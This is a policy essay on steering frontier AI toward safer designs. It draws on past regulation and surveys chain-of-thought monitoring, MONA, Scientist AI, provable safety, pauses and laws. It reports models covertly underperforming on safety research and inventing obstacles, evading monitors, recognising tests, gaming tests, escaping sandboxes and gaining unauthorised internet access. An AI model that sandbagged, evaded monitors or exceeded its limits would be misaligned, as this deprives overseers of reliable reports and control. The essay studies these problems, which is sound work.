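Better batteries for electric cars came from consumer electronics. In 1991 Sony began selling lithium-ion cells for video cameras, and people who wanted lighter laptops and phones paid for the next two decades of improvement. This fits Castaldi and Dosi's point about variety. The cells were worth buying for a camera when they were still far too expensive for a car, so manufacturers could learn to make them cheaply before carmakers needed them.

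Government support then helped carmakers use these batteries. The United States offered buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500, China began subsidising electric cars in 2009, and the European Union limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of the cars each company sold. California's rule, though weakened, also helped by allowing companies that sold many electric cars to sell credits to those that sold too few. In early 2013, Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, after selling $68 million of these credits.

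Battery packs became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2024. In 2024, people bought more than 17 million electric cars (counting plug-in hybrids), over a fifth of all new cars sold worldwide. Almost two-thirds of those electric cars were sold in China. It is hard to say how much of this the subsidies caused, because they expanded production, which made batteries cheaper, which made each car cheaper to subsidise.

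The model of directed technical change predicts that support can end once the new technology is ahead. Electric car sales in China provide some evidence for this, since they kept growing after the national purchase subsidy ended in 2022, although buyers still paid less tax. American policy has been less steady, which is a problem for a redirection that takes thirty years and so spans many elections. The federal tax credit ended in 2025, and Live Science reports that the Trump administration has been revoking the waivers that let California set stricter rules.

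### Comparing the cases with frontier AI

The entries for frontier AI below rate each condition by how favourable it is to redirection.

| Condition | Car emissions | CFCs | Electric cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute or technical fix | Converters within about five years | Known chemicals, not yet in mass production | Poor batteries in 1990, much better ones by the 2010s | Mixed: partial safeguards, but no rival to the trained network |
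| Number of producers | A few large carmakers | A few large chemical companies | A few large carmakers, then many new ones | Fairly favourable: few leading developers, but some models are downloadable |
| Measuring the harm | Easy for each car | Easy in the atmosphere | Easy for each car | Unfavourable: rare harms, and tests that models may recognise |
| Foreign competition | Imports had to meet the same limits | A treaty with trade restrictions | Strong, and China took the lead | Unfavourable: strong, without a binding treaty |
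| Time taken | About 11 years | 9 years from treaty to phase-out in rich countries | 34 years to a fifth of world sales | Unclear: fast product cycles, but possibly little time |

Rules are easier to enforce when there are few producers, which was true of CFCs and seems to be true of frontier AI. A government can inspect a handful of developers and their data centres. But when a chemical company stops making CFCs, it stops adding to the supply, whereas people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep copying them even after its developer stops distributing them. Rules for developers would therefore work best before a dangerous model becomes downloadable.

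The emissions limits applied to every car sold in the United States, so a Japanese carmaker could not undercut Detroit there by selling dirtier cars. This made foreign competition less of an obstacle to cleaner cars. A government could apply the same approach to AI systems on sale to the public, including foreign ones. The rules would not cover a foreign army or a company abroad that uses a powerful model internally. In those cases, other countries would have to cooperate or have their own reasons to prefer the safer design.

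In an early version of the directed technical change model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer country of a two-country world may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. Electric cars are a partial example. Many Chinese drivers now buy them because they are good value. A safer AI design would spread in the same way only if it became at least as useful as the alternatives.

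The harm from AI is much harder to measure than car emissions. Congress could set a legal limit of 0.41 grams per mile without knowing how carmakers would meet it, but legislators have no comparable number for how likely an AI agent is to deceive its overseers. Even an exact limit fails if the product behaves differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and turn up the emissions controls. Researchers had caught the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, apparently without being programmed to. Monitoring real use would help, as it did with Volkswagen, but a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be set before one is observed.

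The time these changes took is encouraging for AI only if its faster product cycles make up for a shorter deadline. Carmakers take several years to design a car, and drivers keep it for a decade or more. AI developers revise their models several times a year and can move most customers to a new one almost immediately. If a safeguard already worked, they could probably adopt it in months, but inventing one could take much longer. The eleven years that carmakers needed may be too long, since Google DeepMind considers it plausible that very powerful systems will arrive by 2030.

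Whether a substitute was available probably explains most of the difference between the successes and California's early failure. The 1970 limits required technology that did not yet exist, but catalyst makers could produce it within a few years. The Montreal Protocol required chemicals that DuPont had already investigated. California required a car that needed a different battery, and battery makers could not have developed one in time under any deadline in the 1990s. AI developers can already monitor agents, restrict their permissions and screen requests, so a law requiring them to do this better would be much like the 1970 standards. A law requiring them to replace the trained network in 2026 would be closer to California's mandate.

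## Safer designs toward which AI could be steered

To avoid repeating California's mistake, a government that wanted to redirect AI would need a design that developers could build. Researchers have proposed several. Some keep the trained network and make it easier to oversee, while others replace it or limit what developers build with it.

### Reasoning that people can read

The smallest proposed change is to keep models' written reasoning readable. A transformer passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers, about 100 in a frontier model, before it produces the next fragment. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Developers introduced this running text, called the chain of thought, to make models more capable, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes its safety value as a coincidence.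 An overseer can read the text, or have another AI system read it, and stop an agent whose notes describe a plan to cheat.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain when monitoring a model's written reasoning works. On a hard enough task, a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning, and people can usually understand it because the model learned from human text. On easier tasks, the model often writes out its reasoning but doesn't have to. Overseers therefore have the best chance of catching harmful plans that require a lot of reasoning, such as sabotage that has to escape notice. They are less likely to catch harmful acts that need little reasoning, and agents will have more opportunities for those as people trust them with more important work.

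Korbak and colleagues also warned that developers could unintentionally destroy this advantage. If they reward only the final answer, the training does not specifically encourage a model to keep its notes in plain English. If they penalise notes that show signs of misbehaviour, the model may learn to leave out those signs without changing its behaviour. A new architecture might also let a model do long calculations without writing them down.

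The early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that test how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Two large reinforcement learning runs had not obviously made models harder to monitor. In another study before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

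The 2025 evaluations also suggested that a small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the small model uses more computation and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this tradeoff the monitorability tax.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that monitorability was lower in Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI also tested how often models could change their written reasoning on request. A model that can do this might also be able to hide things. For reasoning about a thousand text fragments long, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives success rates of 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for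 Astra. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands to tools, with no written reasoning.

OpenAI replies that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is less reassuring if the flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, since a model that writes down less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

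The decline seems to come partly from an attempt to save money. Astra sends some of its internal results back through the same layers before it writes anything, a technique called recurrent depth or looping. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model that runs its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power. He adds that hiding some of the reasoning makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training on its output. A developer therefore has two commercial reasons to adopt looping, and few customers will leave because an overseer can read less of the model's reasoning, which illustrates premise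 3 well.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company has limited the technique, and that the number of sequential steps behind each fragment is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, are more worried about the precedent. He told Pachocki that other companies might go further and asked him to help write an industry standard. Korbak, Balesni and their co-author Jasmine Wang pressed for industry-wide commitments from inside OpenAI until the company dismissed them around the start of October. Korbak believes that was why they were dismissed. OpenAI denies it and says they mishandled sensitive information.

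A standard might not be enough, because models may become harder to monitor whatever architecture developers choose. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Some architecture changes also improved this unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The study calls these measures imperfect proxies but concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. By November, the next public version of Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests, according to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

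Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and take them into account, for example by releasing an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They never claimed that readable reasoning would last. OpenAI has measured monitorability and published the results, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks during training and before release, but the company still released Astra after measuring the decline in monitorability.

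A regulator could go further and limit looping. Engineers can count the sequential steps a network performs between one written fragment and the next, so a law could cap that number, as it caps grams of pollutant per mile. But a better-trained network can do more in the same number of steps, so the limit would probably be useful for only a few years. A strict rule against training the reasoning itself might also make models less safe, since Korbak and colleagues think such training could turn out to improve their behavior.

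### Safer design patterns

Google DeepMind's plan for technical safety includes research on "safer design patterns", which are ways of building a system that make harm easier to prevent or notice. For example, an agent could ask a person before doing anything it can't undo. Developers already know how to build some of these patterns, so a large part of the research aims to reduce how much they hurt performance.

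A more technical example is MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for every step that leads to a high-scoring result, so it can learn to set up a trick several steps ahead. With MONA, developers reward each step for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is, so the agent gains nothing from later consequences that the overseer didn't foresee. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that faulty programs could pass, but MONA did not.

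An agent trained this way can't learn a brilliant plan if its overseer doesn't recognise that the plan is good, and much of the value of reinforcement learning comes from finding such plans. Defenders of the method reply that people can often recognise a good move they would never have thought of, and that other AI systems can help them judge. That seems right for most office work but is less convincing for research at the edge of current understanding, where developers most want their models to excel. The published tests were also small, and a frontier developer would want to know what it would lose by using the method at full scale.

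These patterns leave the trained network alone. Developers would change only rewards and permissions, which they revise with every release anyway, and could combine several patterns. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still one in ten, and the other nine protections add nothing. Safeguards built on the same kind of network could well share weaknesses. For example, a model that can tell when it is under observation might defeat both its monitors and its safety tests. This is a reason to want a design that at least fails for different reasons.

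### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" as a safer design. It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Dung and Mai describe it as a world model that proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference engine that uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities.

The system should keep several theories in play and weight each by how well the evidence supports it:

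P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether an action will cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 90 percent probability of being correct, the chance of harm is 0.1 percent. Under another, which has a 10 percent probability, it is 50 percent. Weighting the two estimates by these probabilities gives a combined chance of about 5 percent. A system that used only the most probable theory would report 0.1 percent, and an operator might go ahead with the action.

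Scientist AI would still consist of neural networks and run on the same chips, but the long-term plan replaces the training recipe. Developers would train both parts from scratch to approximate these probabilities, possibly with a method called GFlowNets, which teaches a network to propose theories in proportion to how probable they are. Dung and Mai think this could conceivably be combined with the present recipe, but say finding out would take substantial research. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Nobody has yet shown a system of this kind that rivals frontier models, so it is unknown how much capability developers would give up by using one.

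One commercial objection to Scientist AI is that buyers want agents. A company with a software bug wants it fixed, and if the AI only explains the bug, someone still has to fix it. A customer could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a few lines of code, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out that action.

Bengio and his colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could work alongside agents as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the chance is too high. A business that wants agents would then have a reason to buy a Scientist AI too. A Scientist AI could also speed up research, including research on how to build safe agents.

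I think this is a good reply, though it makes the proposal much more modest. The world would still be full of agents, and to understand and judge their plans, the guardrail may need to be nearly as capable as they are. If it blocked many harmless actions, it would also make the agents less useful. But because developers would train it differently from the other layers of protection, it might catch failures that those layers miss.

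### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio and others described a more ambitious approach, "guaranteed safe AI", which requires a proof that a system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification, or at least that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

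For example, a neural network might schedule the output of power stations. Physicists understand how current flows through a grid, and the specification could limit each line to its rated load. The verifier would check each proposed schedule, and a simple backup program would take over if a schedule failed the check. Nobody would need to understand the network's weights, so the trained network could stay in use, but only to propose schedules.

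Other dangerous industries already work to numerical risk limits. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) note that American regulators require nuclear reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years. As an illustration, they suggest that AI developers might have to show that the risk of a widespread loss of control is below one in 100,000, a standard that no language model developer could come close to meeting today.

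Engineers have proved some properties of neural networks, such as that small changes to an input will not change the output. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since been funding work on such guarantees through a £59 million programme. Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. Mowshowitz mentions a claim that somebody used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The claimed proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Whether or not that proof holds up, a shortage of people who can write proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle.

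The world model is a much bigger obstacle. A proof about the grid is reliable only if the description of the grid is accurate, and nobody can write equations for how a conversation will affect a lonely teenager or what a new protein will do in the human body. The specification is also difficult, since "do no serious harm" isn't a mathematical statement. Supporters of the approach answer that engineers can begin with systems they understand, and that where they are unsure, they can include every plausible possibility in the world model and require the system to be safe in all of them. AI could also help write the models.

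This is persuasive for power grids and perhaps medical devices, but a general assistant whose world model allowed for every plausible possibility would be permitted to do almost nothing. The drawback of a guarantee is therefore mostly a loss of generality, at least for now, and Dung and Mai warn that people may not use a provably safe system that performs too poorly.

### Tools and narrow systems

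Another option is to give up generality or autonomy from the start. A narrow system does one kind of task, and a tool leaves the decisions to a person. Narrow systems are often tools, but the two don't have to go together. A driverless car is narrow yet acts by itself, while a chatbot without access to other software is a general tool.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is both narrow and a tool. Like frontier models, it uses a trained neural network, a form of attention and the usual chips, but it isn't pretrained on the whole internet and takes no actions. Restricting it to one task has done little to limit its usefulness within its field. Its developers have published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

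The cost would be much higher across the economy, where the objection that buyers want agents is strongest. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the machine takes a minute over each, and a person needs five minutes to approve it. The work takes 600 minutes with approval and 100 without. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the work takes 510 minutes with approval and 10 without, so approval makes it take 51 times as long, up from six. As AI improves, a rule that people must approve everything therefore slows work by a larger factor. Dung and Mai give an extreme case of the same problem. AI systems like those of 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because too many people would profit from ignoring it.

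People who favour tools reply that much of what the public hopes to get from AI, such as new medicines, could come from systems like AlphaFold. They add that a person could approve only the risky steps. If only two of the 100 steps could do serious damage, the fast machine takes 20 minutes with approval of those two and 10 minutes without any approval, and many businesses would accept that delay. But a tool that works this way has become an agent with a safer design pattern, and it is hard to know in advance which two steps could do serious damage.

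Neither reply would stop a company from selling fully autonomous general agents to those who still prefer them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre therefore proposed in 2025 that governments prohibit systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and allow those that lack at least one of the three. According to Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, such bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. Countries have prevented human reproductive cloning largely because hardly anyone wants it. In the 1990s the United States failed to restrict the export of strong encryption because anyone could copy the code. Frontier AI needs data centres that are hard to hide, which favours a ban, but demand for agents is very high and published weights are as easy to copy as encryption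 software.

Making AI systems narrow also protects people from some dangers better than others. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at a small drug company made a program that normally avoided toxic molecules look for them instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A program like that won't hide its actions from its overseers, but it could be very useful to someone who wants to poison people.

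### The order in which technologies arrive

Even if one of these designs worked, a pessimist could argue that somebody would eventually build the dangerous kind anyway. In his 2009 technology completion conjecture, Bostrom proposed more generally that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg's example is the helicopter, since Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew several centuries before anyone achieved it.

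The conjecture concerns what a civilisation is able to do over the whole of the future. It does not mean that people will build every possible machine, because there are far too many. Sandberg calls it, in a sense, a denial of path dependence, but only in the long run, so a century in which the wrong design prevailed would count as temporary.

Bostrom also coined the term "differential technological development" for the strategy people might adopt if the conjecture is true. In Sandberg's version, people advance technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it, so that the protection arrives first. Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi may have been the earliest to try it. During the Warring States period, they developed and spread methods of defending cities to make wars of conquest impractical. The strategy focuses on the gap between the arrivals of two technologies, which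 need not be rivals, whereas the economists' model of directed technical change is about which of two rival technologies gets ahead.

A protective technology can modify a dangerous one, defend against it or replace it. For AI, a monitor that reads agents' reasoning is a modification, and software that repairs security flaws before an attacker finds them is a defense. Scientist AI was meant as a replacement but may end up being used as a monitor.

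The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually develop all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in each year without protection. If protection arrives ten years later, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If it arrives two years later, the chance is about 10 percent, and if it arrives first, there is no unprotected period. Provided that people survive to develop them, all three worlds end up with the same technologies, and the conjecture is true in each. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination. He sees no strong reason why it had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks that if it had come first, it would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

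The conjecture also leaves room for choice because it predicts only that people will obtain each capability through some technology, not through a particular one. If a readable system and an unreadable one can both do a scientist's work, building either satisfies the conjecture. People might still build the other later, but they would have less to gain from it.

The order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive would sometimes make little difference. If the protection still left a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, the chance over a century would be 63 percent, and a head start of a few years would hardly change that. The order may also be impossible to change. A telegraph needs electricity, and nobody could have properly tested a monitor for AI agents before such agents existed. And if safety work brings the dangerous technology forward by the same amount as the protection,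 the gap between them stays the same. Training on human feedback arguably did something like this, since it made language models better behaved and also turned them into a product that attracted heavy investment.

A safe substitute also does little about an unsafe AI system that someone else runs, unless it can detect or resist that system. Sandberg expects that someone will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to conceal, even if governments ban them. If he is right, protection against people who refuse to cooperate is worth more than a safer design that they can decline to use.

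AI may also be starting to affect the order in which safety and capabilities advance, because researchers increasingly use it for both kinds of work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* discusses a finding that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Astra, when given safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either capabilities work or safety work. Astra met about 16 percent of the hidden marking criteria under the capabilities description and about 10 percent under the safety description. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said that there was no evidence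 of a strategy and suggested that the model may find such tasks suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that relied on such a model for all its research would unintentionally make slower progress on safety than on capabilities.

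## Attempts to steer frontier AI since 2023

A safer design will arrive first only if developers choose to work on it or are made to. Since 2023, people have tried to influence developers through open letters, voluntary pauses, laws and talks between governments. Most of these attempts targeted the speed of AI development or what outsiders know about the systems, and few targeted the direction of development.

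| Attempt | What it acted on | Who decided | Binding? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mainly rate | Signatories appealed to developers and governments | No | No leading developer announced a pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Rate and direction | Signatories appealed to the world at large | No | Developers carried on |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Rate | 1,386 employees appealed to the US government | No | Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea |
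| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Rate, and the security of training | OpenAI | No | Training resumed within weeks |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Use, by withholding a release | OpenAI | No | A later version was public by November |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Rate | Anthropic | No | Due to last until at least January |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Outsiders' knowledge, with powers over release | EU legislators | Yes | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
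| California's frontier AI law | Outsiders' knowledge | State legislators | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Outsiders' knowledge | State legislators | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Use | State legislators | Yes | In force since August 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Outsiders' knowledge and internal controls | The president and six companies | No | Companies decide how to carry it out |
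| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Governments' knowledge of incidents | Two governments | No | They planned another exchange by November |

### Open letters

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and they wanted researchers to use the pause to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI four months later.

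In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. His argument is stronger against a pause for studying how agents misbehave than against one for developing alternatives to the trained network. Researchers could have developed alternatives without any agents to study, and the alternatives were less far behind at the time. The letter's signatories, however, asked for improvements to existing systems.

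The same institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Over 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such a ban would affect the direction of AI development as well as its rate, since developers could still build narrower or weaker systems. But the statement did not explain how to tell when a system was approaching superintelligence.

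In July 2026, employees of AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask for a slowdown. The signatories think that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. One signatory added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

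Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He said he wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and finally those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

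*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) finds that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

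### Pauses and delays

OpenAI had already paused some of its work by then. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped frontier training in August, after an incident with its agents, and moved resources to safety. It paused reinforcement learning for new products for two weeks and its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused again in September after a research model gained unauthorised access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

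During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its training environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

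At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. By November, OpenAI had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving the earlier model may have prevented some harm, but it delayed the product line by only a few weeks.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January to improve their security and alignment, and that it may extend the delay. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical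 staff had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following them.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when the delay ends. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for investors, and it released new models in September and November during its slowdown campaign. The newsletter accepts that a training run was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also accepted at least one longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

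The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If progress stopped for six weeks and otherwise continued at that speed, the average over a year would still be about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The actual slowdown will be smaller because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments.

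### A waiting period and a cap

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable successors, though safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version.

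How much research is lost by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds it up. Suppose research is a fraction *g* faster with the new model than with its predecessor, which researchers can keep using. A wait of *w* days then loses about *gw* days of research at the old speed. If the new model makes research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait loses about a day and a half and a 90-day wait loses nine days. If it doubles the speed of research, the same waits lose 14 and 90 days. The rule would hardly matter while each model helped only a little, and would slow development most when AI was speeding it up most. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which fits this arithmetic well. But a developer could weaken the rule by describing capabilities research as safety work, and under the voluntary version Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

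For the most capable models, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a regulator could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei gives no figures.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits as safeguards improved. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures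 for better models. A model that gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in 16, on geometric average, has a perplexity of 16.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a page of text, but one developer cuts the page into 200 fragments and the other into 250. If the first model has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 16^(200/250), or about 9, and looks much better even though it predicts the text equally well. Averaging per letter instead of per fragment would remove this problem. Developers would still have to test on the same text and make sure none of their models had seen it in training.

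A threshold based on monitoring would influence the direction of AI development, because developers could reach the next level of capability only with designs that people could still oversee. Companies would then have a commercial reason to avoid architectures that hide a model's reasoning. But UA.News notes in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that OpenAI did not specify what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

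### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as uses of AI. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require measures to reduce its risks, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

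The Commission could in principle use these powers to change a design, by taking a model off the market until its developer made it easier to monitor. So far, EU officials have left the choice of method to developers. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists ways to reduce risk, including transparency into a model's written reasoning and quantitative guarantees about its behaviour, but developers who sign it may choose other ways. The Act also applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so it offers much less protection against a model that a developer uses only internally.

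California's law applies to large developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which partly fills the gap in the European rules. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

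Earlier versions of these state laws went further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped this rule when it amended the act. In both states, politicians agreed more easily on disclosure than on limits to what companies could build or release. California's penalties are also modest, at most $1 million per violation, whereas the maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

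Disclosure rules rely on companies to describe their real practices. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with the Californian law and has a separate policy of its own. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will produce one document for the regulator and another that it actually uses. He also doubts that any wording of a requirement for risk reports could stop an unwilling company from satisfying it with empty text. Even so, employees, journalists and courts can compare a published plan with what the company did.

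Illinois has regulated one use of AI since August 2025, when it banned AI systems from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use them for administrative work. The ban may protect patients, but a developer can comply by changing what it offers in Illinois, without training its models differently.

### The White House accord and talks with China

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still make a difference by giving the companies' safety staff a commitment to appeal to. It also commits Meta and xAI to the principle of outside checks, which they had been less involved than Anthropic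 in arranging.

Four days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. China used a different name for the talks. Neither government promised to restrict its developers. But a warning from one country about an escaped agent could help the other contain it, so both have an interest in receiving such warnings even if they disagree on other matters.

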